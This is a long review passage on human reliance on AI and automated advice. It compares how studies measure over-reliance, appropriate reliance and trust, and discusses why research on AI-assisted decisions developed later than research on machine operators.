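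Participants judged their own choices poorly. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had done so correctly.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could check them by following links or searching the web before giving their own answers. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw shading on uncertain words. Others saw no sign of uncertainty.

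Shading made people agree with the model more often. The other two kinds of score did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked links and web pages less. None of the scores reliably improved accuracy.

People checked less, much as operators in the milk plant seldom monitored a pump they trusted. Here, though, people seem to have used the scores in place of their own checks. The scores are a poor substitute if the model is confident when it is wrong, as language models often are. The researchers deliberately used the scores unfiltered, without selecting accurate ones. They also used a different method and display for each kind of score, so they could not separate the effect of detail from that of presentation.

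Shading uncertain words increased agreement in one experiment and made people more reluctant to follow advice in another. Some of the difference may be because participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment had already committed to an answer. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found that people relied less on predictions when they saw any uncertainty, and that the drop was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge.

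The wording of a model's reply can affect people much as a score does. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people saw a geography question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on weak or moderate ones. This was sensible, since they had only the opening words to judge by. The danger comes from models that use strong wording when they are wrong.

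Most of these experiments require people to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports studies in which participants could decline. In one study, they declined 36 per cent of the time without AI advice, and far less often when they could ask an AI. An experiment that requires an answer every time would not detect this effect. Access to advice also nearly doubled participants' confidence, from an average of 29.6.

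### Are people more accurate with a model than without?

Advice was right about half the time in the experiments by Suresh and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues. The figures for animals and crowds with advice average the results for correct and wrong recommendations.

| Task | People alone | Advice | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Suresh and colleagues) | 58.7% | 50% | 56.3% |
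| Crowds (Suresh and colleagues) | 71.9% | 50% | 62.9% |
| LSAT questions (Bo and colleagues) | 36.0% | about 50% | 46.1% |

In each task, the accuracy of people with advice fell between their accuracy without it and the accuracy of the advice itself, so the advice helped them only when it was more accurate than they were and otherwise made them worse. This pattern would also occur if people followed a fixed share of the advice regardless of its quality. People rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but the difference was too small to make them more accurate than both the advice and people working without it.

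Bo and colleagues calculate that participants could have scored 62.1 per cent on the LSAT questions by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's. That figure looks a little low, because if half the advice was right, regardless of who received it, at least one of the two answers should have been correct about 68 per cent of the time. Participants may have received good advice somewhat less often than planned, but they still scored at least 16 points below what they could have achieved. With the jars, their average error hardly changed, from 45.7 to 47.0 per cent, but it would have fallen to 29.0 per cent if they had always chosen the better of the two estimates.

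Real models are usually right more than half the time. Suresh and colleagues' models scored between 72 and 93 per cent in testing. If the recommendations had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had responded to them in the same way, people's accuracy would have been about 77 per cent for animals and 79 per cent for crowds. That is better than they did alone, but slightly worse than the 80 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

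When a model is much more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that makes them follow it will raise their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, in which the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time. Explanations improved people's decisions in that experiment but also made people more willing to accept the model's mistakes.

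Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models could do better together if they made different mistakes. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, one model agreed with the majority answer on only 40 per cent of the first 20 cases, but it was right on all six that most people got wrong. Someone who gave the majority answers and knew when to switch to this model's could have got all 20 right, compared with 14 using the model that always agreed with the majority. Yet people later relied less on this model than on any other in the experiment.

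## How is reliance measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Lu and Yin counted how often people switched to a model's answer, while Suresh and colleagues checked whether people's answers were right. In the milk plant, researchers timed how long a pump stayed on automatic. These are all measures of reliance in the broad sense, but two people can score the same on one and very differently on another.

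### Measures used with operators

Most of what an operator does with a machine comes down to a share or a time.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time on automatic | time on automatic ÷ total running time |
| Compliance | alarms the operator acts on ÷ all alarms |
| Reliance (narrow sense) | silent checks on which the operator does nothing ÷ all silent checks |
| Reaction time | time of response − time of alarm, averaged over the alarms answered |
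| Take-over rate | events in which the operator takes over ÷ all events |

An operator who acts on 98 of the pump's 140 alarms has a compliance of 70 per cent. Reaction time can give a different impression because it leaves out unanswered alarms. An operator who ignores 130 alarms and answers the other ten within a second looks very compliant by that measure. A take-over rate can also mislead if each person meets only one event, as in the trust fall, where the rate of 71 per cent describes the group rather than any single driver.

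None of these formulas accounts for whether the operator was right to choose automatic or manual control. Leaving a pump on automatic 64 per cent of the time may be too much if the automatic controller is bad and too little if it is good.

Questionnaires measure people's attitude towards a system (trust) rather than their behaviour (reliance). Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People respond to 12 items about a system, and the researcher adds or averages their responses to get a single trust score.

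### The same 100 questions, answered by two people

Studies of AI advice usually have a right answer for each case, so researchers can also check whether people were right to rely on the advice. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see a model's answers, and then answer again. At first, each of them is right on 70 questions, and the model is right on 80. For each person, the person and the model are both right on 58 questions, only the model is right on 22, only the person is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8.

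Anna switches to the model's answer on 15 of the 22 and 5 of the 12. Ben switches on 20 of the 22 and none of the 12. Neither changes an answer that matches the model's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two commonest behavioural measures:

agreement = final answers that match the model's ÷ all answers

switching = changes to the model's answer ÷ questions on which person and model first disagreed

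Anna and Ben both finally agree with the model on 86 per cent of the questions, and switch to its answer in 20 of their 34 disagreements, or 59 per cent. By these measures they rely on it equally. But Anna's final accuracy is 80 per cent (58 + 15 + 7 right answers), no better than the model's, and Ben's is 90 per cent (58 + 20 + 12).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how wide such gaps can be. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and a person follows 70 per cent of its recommendations, the person's final accuracy can be anything from 40 to 100 per cent. Anna and Ben each follow 86 per cent of the answers of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, so the final accuracy of either could be anything from 66 to 94 per cent.

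When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 jellybeans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 450 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The formula does not use the actual number of beans, so the weight has the same limitation as agreement and switching.

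### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that do account for whether the advice was right or wrong. They selected 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, from 729 search results. They found three views of appropriate reliance in these experiments and call them traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The table applies the three views to Anna's and Ben's answers.

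| First answer, advice and final answer | Anna | Ben | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 58 | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 8 | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 15 | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
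| Wrong, right, wrong | 7 | 2 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 5 | 0 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 7 | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer:

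over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The model is wrong on 20 questions. Anna gives the same wrong answer on 13 of them, so her over-reliance is 65 per cent. Ben does so on 8, so his is 40 per cent, although he had already given all eight wrong answers before he saw the advice. Under-reliance is 9 per cent for Anna (7 of 80) and 2.5 per cent for Ben (2 of 80).

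Another ten studies took the appropriateness view, which excludes questions where the person and the model agree from the start. Only two took the dominance view, which is about whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. A change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view but as good reliance under the other two.

Researchers also use different formulas for over-reliance itself. Raees and Papangelis also give a version that divides the number of right answers a person abandoned by the total number of disagreements. By that formula, Anna's over-reliance is 5 out of 34, or 15 per cent. Dividing instead by the 12 questions on which only she was right gives 42 per cent. The figures of 65, 42 and 15 per cent all come from the same 100 answers, so over-reliance can be compared across studies only if they use the same formula.

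Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly online workers, and about 45 per cent set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. This affects how far the results apply to professionals, and it also affects the measures. A novice will seldom be right when a good model is wrong, so a measure of how well people resist wrong advice may rest on few answers. The review covers only part of the research on AI advice, because it left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

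### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They leave out agreements because a researcher cannot tell whether someone who gives the same answer as the model followed its advice or their own judgement. For the remaining questions they use a pair of measures:

relative AI reliance = changes from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ questions on which only the model was right

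relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ questions on which only the person was right

Anna scores 68 per cent (15 of 22) and 58 per cent (7 of 12). Ben scores 91 per cent (20 of 22) and 100 per cent (12 of 12).

Neither score alone shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random on 30 per cent of disagreements will, on average, have an AI reliance of 30 per cent and a self-reliance of 70 per cent. For anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, the two scores add up to 100 per cent on average, however often they switch. The amount above 100 therefore measures how well a person distinguishes the two. It is 26 points for Anna and 91 for Ben.

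Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the model's advice was wrong. Each person answered, saw the advice and answered again. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the model.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
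| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without highlighting switched on about 30 per cent of the questions where switching was right and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their self-reliance of 71.9 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, was high because they seldom switched.

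With highlighting, those figures rose to 39 and 31 per cent. Only the first rise was significant, and Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply followed more advice of every kind. As with the two risk groups in the 2017 alarm experiment, the contrast between a significant and a non-significant result is weak evidence. The change in accuracy is better evidence. Since the model was right slightly less often than the people were, switching to its answers at random would have lowered their accuracy a little. People with highlighting gained 2.4 percentage points and people without it lost 1.6, a significant difference (p = .02). The highlighting probably helped people choose which advice to follow, but not by much. Accuracy after advice was not significantly better than before it, so nobody achieved appropriate reliance as Schemmer and colleagues define it, which requires person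 and model together to be more accurate than either alone.

Other experiments show why a single score can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, as would happen if people had simply become more willing to follow the model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent). When most advice is right, following more of it raises such a score even if people are no better at spotting mistakes.

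### What could the person have known?

All of these measures judge each answer in hindsight. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that a person can make a sensible choice and still be wrong. They compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. The comparison needs four scores:

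- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the person's first answer or always using the model's, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is the imaginary decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best score that decision-maker could reach while following the model on the same share of disagreements as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

The possible gain from combining person and model is R − R₀. Guo and colleagues divide what the person loses into two parts:

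reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong cases. For Anna and Ben, R₀ is 80, the model's score. If the imaginary decision-maker could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right, R would be 92, since only the eight shared errors would remain. With only 20 switches, the best possible score is 90. Anna and Ben therefore each have a reliance loss of 2 ÷ 12, or 17 per cent of the possible gain. Ben has no discrimination loss, while Anna's is 10 ÷ 12, or 83 per cent. Anna's two losses add up to the whole possible gain.

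By this standard both of them under-rely, because they follow the model on 59 per cent of disagreements and the ideal is 65 per cent (22 of 34). By Schoeffer and colleagues' measure both over-rely, because they follow 86 per cent of all recommendations and the model is right on only 80 per cent. The measures disagree because they treat the eight shared errors differently. Schoeffer and colleagues' ideal person would reject the model's answer on those eight as well, even though it matches their own. Guo and colleagues' decision-maker can only choose between their own answer and the model's, which are the same on those eight.

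The benchmark also depends on the information in the cases. If nothing in them showed whether the person or the model was right, it would be best to follow the model on all 34 disagreements. The ideal reliance would then be 100 per cent, and the benchmark would fall to 80, the same as the baseline. This agrees with Dzindolet and colleagues' older rule that always following a better aid is not misuse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect knowledge sets the benchmark too high. They also calculated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions about the experiments they reanalysed did not change.

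Bansal and colleagues gave people law school entrance questions with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. They suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people over-rely on the model. Guo and colleagues found that people in this experiment did follow the model a little too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate a model is overall may correct how often they follow it without showing them when to follow it. In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, by contrast, the benchmark was barely above the model's own score, so people had almost no chance of improving on the model, whatever help they received.

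### The cost of asking for a first answer

Researchers can calculate these losses, and Schemmer and colleagues' paired measures, only if they know what a person would have answered without advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first and then saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may stick to it, which could explain why so few participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment took good advice.

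Two reanalyses suggest that asking people to answer before they see advice makes them follow it less, but doesn't make them better at choosing when to follow it. Guo and colleagues looked at an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found something similar in an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. People who answered first followed the model less, which brought them closer to the ideal amount of reliance, but they were also less accurate. A scan reader who sees the label along with the scan may therefore over-rely more than most published figures suggest.

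### What people say and what they do

Agreement, switching and the losses all describe behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues argue that none of them can substitute for a measure of trust, because trust is an attitude, and an attitude makes a behaviour more likely but does not determine it. Researchers who use only a questionnaire may wrongly infer reliance from trust, and those who record only behaviour may make the reverse mistake. Scharowski and colleagues suggest measuring both.

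How much people say they rely on an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the two measures correlated at 0.425, which means one accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the model more were more likely to take its advice, whether good or bad, so trust was not associated with knowing when to follow it. They asked about trust only at the end, so hindsight may have affected the answers.

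A change to a system can also affect trust without much affecting reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system brought people's confidence in it closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

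Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found the reverse, a change in decisions without a change in stated trust. They showed people the probabilities that a model gave for rain or for the repayment of a loan. Such probabilities are often too extreme, and a standard correction, also called calibration, adjusts them so that it rains on about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance. Nizri and colleagues then added a second correction for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory's usual formula is:

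w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is how large it seems. With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used, 90 per cent feels like 79 per cent and 10 per cent feels like 17 per cent. They reversed the distortion by showing a true chance of 80 per cent as over 90 per cent, so that it would feel like 80.

In the first experiment, 150 people rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people said how likely they were to approve a loan, and could win or lose up to 10 cents on each decision. Each person went through 20 cases with one of five versions of the model, learned the outcome after each case, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

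The standard correction alone barely changed how closely decisions followed the predictions. In both experiments, the correlation between predictions and decisions was higher with both corrections than with the standard one alone. Stated trust did not differ significantly among the versions, except that it was lower for one with randomly chosen outcomes. This helps answer a question left open by Zhang and colleagues' work on confidence scores, because it shows that people can use a number on the screen to decide about a case without changing their opinion of the model that produced it.

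The rise in correlation may not mean that people gave the predictions more weight. The second correction pushes probabilities towards 0 and 100, and more widely spread predictions correlate better with decisions even if people respond to each percentage point as before. The trust question did detect a model whose predictions were useless, but it could easily have missed a modest difference in trust between the others, because with 30 or 35 people per version the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

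## Has deciding with AI been studied less than running machines, and why?

Nizri and colleagues describe the link between calibration (correcting a model's probabilities), AI-assisted decisions and trust as relatively under-explored. That is a narrow question, but other researchers have made broader claims of neglect. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, wrote that studies of trust in automation had dealt mainly with automated tasks and industrial machinery. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported "notably less work" on trust in autonomous systems and AI than on trust in automated systems and traditional expert systems. Scharowski and colleagues object that researchers on explainable AI confuse trust with reliance, which is a criticism of how the research is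 done rather than how much of it there is.

Claims of neglect can rest on two different comparisons.

| | Running or supervising a machine | Deciding case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that follows fixed rules | Pump controller | Expert system |
| Technology that learned from data | Self-driving car | Model that labels scans |

Konaev and colleagues compare research on older and newer technology. They count expert systems as well studied, although such systems give advice, and one of their examples of newer technology is a convoy of driverless army trucks. Whether researchers have studied operators more than people who decide with a machine's advice is a separate question, and someone could be right about one and wrong about the other.

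### What the counts can and cannot show

*Twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives counts of the newer research. A Google Scholar search for the phrase "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020 (an average of 380 a year) and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023 (about 2,440 a year).

Some of this growth comes from a change in vocabulary. An author writing in 2005 about a computer that advises doctors would probably have called it a decision aid or an expert system, so a search for "trust in AI" would miss the paper. The phrase also appears in work that includes no measurements, such as essays on ethics and regulation.

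Benk and colleagues therefore also made a stricter count. They searched five databases for publications from 2000 to 2023, screened 15,144 results and kept 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. The yearly number grew steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021, but growth slowed in 2022 and 2023, when the phrase was spreading fastest. They suggest that the field may be stagnating. Writing about trust in AI may instead have grown faster than experiments on it.

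Even the stricter count covers more than research on AI-assisted decisions. It includes studies of robots and self-driving cars, and about a quarter of the studies come from robotics, human-robot interaction or transport. AI-assisted decision making is one of four themes that Benk and colleagues identify, alongside robots, systems that work in a team with people, and consumer products such as chatbots.

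The count also leaves out studies that measured only reliance, so whether a study was included depends heavily on what its researchers called their measure. Yin and colleagues, whose paper is among the ten most cited in the review, counted how often people switched to a model's answer and called this trust. A study that counted the same switches but called them reliance would not have qualified.

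Most importantly, the review leaves out studies of plant operators. Benk and colleagues excluded automated machinery on the grounds that traditional automation does not learn. Their figures show that research on trust in AI grew quickly, but not whether it is now larger or smaller than research on operators. To find out, someone would have to search for both kinds of study with the same criteria, include studies that recorded only behaviour, and sort them all by what the participants were doing.

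Two other reviews deal more directly with people deciding with AI. Benk and colleagues report that Vereschak and colleagues found 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decision making, published between 2005 and 2020, in a single digital library. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 80 papers in which people made decisions with AI, mainly from conferences held between 2018 and 2021. The two collections probably overlap, but either is large enough to show that such studies were no longer rare by 2021.

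### Decision aids under other names

Researchers also studied people deciding with a machine's advice long before this was called AI-assisted decision making. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied what they called automation bias in aircraft cockpits, the tendency to go by an automated message instead of looking for other information. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid when it is wrong. AI researchers now call errors of commission over-reliance.

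Radiologists have worked since around the same time with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Researchers have compared how well people read scans with and without the marks. Radiologists using this software are in almost exactly the same position as the scan reader with a model's label. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, who judged slides with an aid's answer in view, were also making decisions rather than running a machine. Yu and colleagues themselves mention an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on an automated decision support system, in which people responded similarly to the operators in Muir's plant studies.

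The concepts also carried over fairly easily from studies of machine operators to studies of people deciding with AI. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance to systems that sort cases into two classes. It cites work on automation bias as evidence that people use intelligent systems badly.

Psychologists had spent decades studying how people take advice from each other. The weight of advice, a common measure in AI experiments, comes from this research, as does Lu and Yin's main idea. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to regard their own view as objective and to discount advisers who disagree with them. People also put more trust in advisers who agree with them on questions they feel sure about. Lu and Yin asked whether people judge a machine learning model in the same way.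 They were right that few researchers had studied this for models, but they could draw on a good deal of evidence about human advisers.

Another line of research concerns algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people relied too little on an aid after seeing it outperform them, even with money at stake. Business magazines were already telling managers how to overcome aversion to algorithms by the time Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) presented evidence of the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*.

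Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on people and automated agents in fields including economics, medicine and aeronautics. The findings seemed contradictory. Some studies found algorithm aversion, some found algorithm appreciation, and others found automation bias, or complacency, which means failing to monitor a machine properly. Chugunova and Sele suggest that who has the final say explains much of the conflict. People seem willing to take a machine's advice, sometimes too willing, as long as they make the decision, but they dislike handing it over completely.

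All this makes it hard to maintain that researchers ignored people who decide with machines. It does not prove that they studied such people as much as operators, because nobody has counted these studies either. Many would also be hard to classify, and the result of a count could favour either group depending on where they were placed. In Yu and colleagues' own experiment, for example, 22 people inspected drinking glasses on an imaginary production line. A red light came on when an automatic monitor judged a glass faulty. With no other information about the glass, participants chose whether to examine it or let it pass, and then saw whether it was sound. An alarm researcher would say that they complied with the light when it came on or relied on it when it stayed off, while an AI researcher would say that they accepted or rejected a recommendation in each case.

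The search by Benk and colleagues would also miss much of the earlier work. It covered only papers published from 2000 onward, and its terms included "expert system" and "recommender system" but not "automation", "alarm" or "decision aid".

Much of the early work on decision aids came from human factors or was about cockpits and military tasks. Research on algorithm aversion often compares an algorithm with a human adviser, which is a different question from when a person should overrule a machine. The claim that deciding with AI has been studied less is therefore true only in a narrower sense. Research on people who use learned models in offices, courts and clinics began later than research on operators, and some of the questions operator researchers asked still get little attention there.

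### Why the research started late

The simplest explanation is that predictions from machine learning reached those workplaces late. Until the 1990s, most computer tools for decision makers collected and arranged information, and people drew their own conclusions from it. Tools that recommended a decision became more common in the 2000s, and those based on machine learning spread even later.

Research on trust and reliance began later for people deciding with AI than for machine operators. Yu and colleagues trace the study of trust in machines to industrial automation. Lu and Yin describe studies of reliance on machine learning as a new line of research that followed the widespread use of machine learning. Lai and colleagues found that the number of papers on human-AI decision making rose sharply in the five years before their survey. In Benk and colleagues' review, papers with keywords about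 AI-assisted decisions are more recent, on average, than those with keywords about robots.

The later arrival of learned models probably explains why there were few studies of people deciding with AI, although this is an inference from the documented dates. Such studies did not strictly need learned models. Bauhs and Cooke tested advice from an expert system in 1994, and Dzindolet and colleagues studied reliance on an aid around 2000 by simulating its answers. But the later arrival can't explain what researchers have left out since about 2018, when many learned models were already in use.

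A second explanation is that accidents drew attention to operators, and that aviation, defence and transport had money to study them. For example, Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) describes a pipeline that released nearly a million gallons of crude oil into wetlands and rivers in Michigan in 2010. Its operators had repeatedly ignored critical alarms because earlier false alarms had made them less sensitive to new ones. A spill of that size leads to an investigation that covers what the operators did.

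Mistakes at a desk can be just as serious but are easier to overlook. Axios also describes a 2016 case in which a pharmacist picked the wrong drug from a computer list because the names were similar. A nurse noticed but gave the patient the drug anyway, assuming the electronic record was correct. The error might have remained unknown outside the hospital if the patient had not been obviously harmed.

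Military and commercial organisations also seem to have taken an interest. Dzindolet and colleagues wrote their early report for the US Army Research Laboratory, and Raeth and Reising wrote theirs for the Air Force. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, has studied how aviators use automation and concluded that questionnaires about trust are not enough to predict that use. One of the researchers behind the trust fall, which Miller, Johns and colleagues reported in *Behavioral Measurement of Trust in Automation*, worked for Renault, though this does not prove that Renault paid for the experiment.

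It is plausible that accidents or sponsors caused the difference in the amount of research, but this evidence does not establish it. Funding records would be better evidence if they showed grants for operator research rising after particular accidents, or falling when a sponsor lost interest.

Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI focused directly on trust between people and machines. Most tried to build trust into the system by making it more transparent, reliable or robust. The military wanted soldiers to treat AI as a trusted partner and funded research on the technology, but this did not automatically lead to studies of the soldiers, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

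The best-documented case of a public failure prompting research concerns AI-assisted decisions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into bias in an algorithm that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Lai and colleagues say that this kind of prediction has attracted a lot of research interest since. In their survey, 11 papers used a version of the task or asked about bail, compared with eight for all of medicine. Convenience may have contributed, because the data behind the article became a popular source of cases for experiments. Even so, the case suggests that a scandal can prompt research on decisions, as accidents may have prompted research on operators.

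### Why some questions still get little attention

The remaining gaps are mostly about how people's trust and reliance develop. Fike, Wang and Bashir, in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, say that researchers have widely studied what makes an AI seem trustworthy, such as explanations or signs of authority, but have paid less attention to how people then adjust their reliance. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), most controlled studies record whether people accept a suggestion after seeing it, but don't show how they weighed the evidence or what made them decide.

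Among the 128 most cited papers in Benk and colleagues' review, 84 per cent reported only one study and 69 per cent measured trust only once. Lee and Moray, by contrast, asked their participants about trust after every trial.

That contrast is a little unfair because Lee and Moray's experiment was unusually thorough. *The trust fall* measured overall trust only at the end, and Chancey and Bliss's 2015 experiment on alarms measured it halfway through. Nobody has worked out what share of operator studies measured trust repeatedly. The 128 papers also include studies of robots and cars. The figures are therefore good evidence that researchers who study AI seldom track trust over time, but weak evidence that those who study operators do so more often.

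#### Separate journals

One possible reason for these gaps is that the two groups of researchers publish in different places. Only 34 of the 1,156 studies in Benk and colleagues' review, or about 3 per cent, come from human factors and ergonomics. Computer science and human-computer interaction together account for ten times as many. The 3 per cent is a share of the research on trust in AI. It does not show how much of human factors research is about decision aids, since the search would have missed papers that used only the term "automation".

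The two kinds of study remain separate even though many of the studies cite human factors research. Lee and See's review is cited by 25.9 per cent of the studies, more than any other work. Most of the other influential works also come from human factors, including Parasuraman and Riley, which a tenth of the studies cite.

Researchers often cite these works without making much use of them. Of the 128 papers that Benk and colleagues examined, 56 used no theoretical model of trust, and only six used one to derive their hypotheses about trust in AI. Many gave a definition from an older work in their introduction but did not return to it when discussing their results.

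Benk and colleagues do not always describe individual papers accurately. They write that Zhang and colleagues found that explanations can improve trust calibration, but only the confidence scores had a visible effect in that study. Still, occasional errors like this would not account for the difference between six papers and sixty.

Other reviews show the same separation. Lai and colleagues started from conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, so they would have found human factors papers only by following up references. Chugunova and Sele say the fields they covered sometimes have little exchange. They mostly traced citations and looked through journals by hand, because the fields used such different terms that a keyword search would have missed too much.

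The division between journals is therefore well documented, but its effect on the research is inferred. More contact between the two fields might not be enough to change the experiments. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured only behaviour, even though their study was one of the six that built on a theory of trust.

#### Accuracy and explanations

Many computer scientists studied trust because they wanted to know whether a new method worked, and testing it with people was one way to find out. The most cited paper in Benk and colleagues' review, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced LIME, a technique for explaining a model's individual predictions. By May 2023 the paper had 9,120 citations, 13 times as many as the next most cited. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people questions such as whether they would trust a prediction, but did not define trust. They hardly needed a definition, because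 they were interested in the explanations.

Lai and colleagues note that few papers at large AI conferences such as AAAI and NeurIPS include experiments with human participants. Lai and Tan, who ran the hotel review experiment, made a similar point in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), urging machine learning researchers to study how people use models as well as improving the models.

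Lu and Yin point out that machine learning models can be too complex to understand and that every prediction is uncertain. Researchers studying decisions with AI therefore concentrated on what they could tell people about a model, such as its accuracy, its confidence in a prediction or the reasons for that prediction. By contrast, a pump operator seldom needs to know how the controller reached its latest setting.

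These interests affect how researchers design experiments. Researchers can test whether an explanation raises trust by showing it to half the participants and comparing the two groups once, but to find out when a person will stop relying on a model, they have to follow that person through a series of the model's successes and failures. Schemmer and colleagues say that earlier research on AI advice mostly tried to maximise reliance, trust or acceptance. Researchers with that aim have little reason to ask when people should reject the advice.

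The same habits may explain why mediation analyses like Chancey and colleagues' are hard to do with this research. Benk and Sokol describe how researchers usually test whether trust in an AI tool is appropriate: they vary how trustworthy the tool is and measure how much people rely on it. If the number of times someone follows the model is used to measure both trust and reliance, researchers can't calculate how much of the change in reliance came through trust. A separate trust rating, taken before the behaviour it is supposed to explain, would be easy to add.

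The focus on accuracy and explanations is the best-documented reason for the remaining gaps, since researchers in the field describe it themselves. This focus has also produced knowledge that operator research lacks, especially about confidence scores and different kinds of explanation. Researchers studying operators seldom needed to ask how someone would respond to a new probability with every case.

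#### Cheap online experiments

A researcher with a web page and a modest budget can recruit a thousand people in a few days, which makes it possible to detect small effects. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, about 400 people saw each stated accuracy. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. For the trust fall to have the same chance, the difference would have had to be about 0.9. Online experiments are therefore very good for comparing several versions of a display or an explanation.

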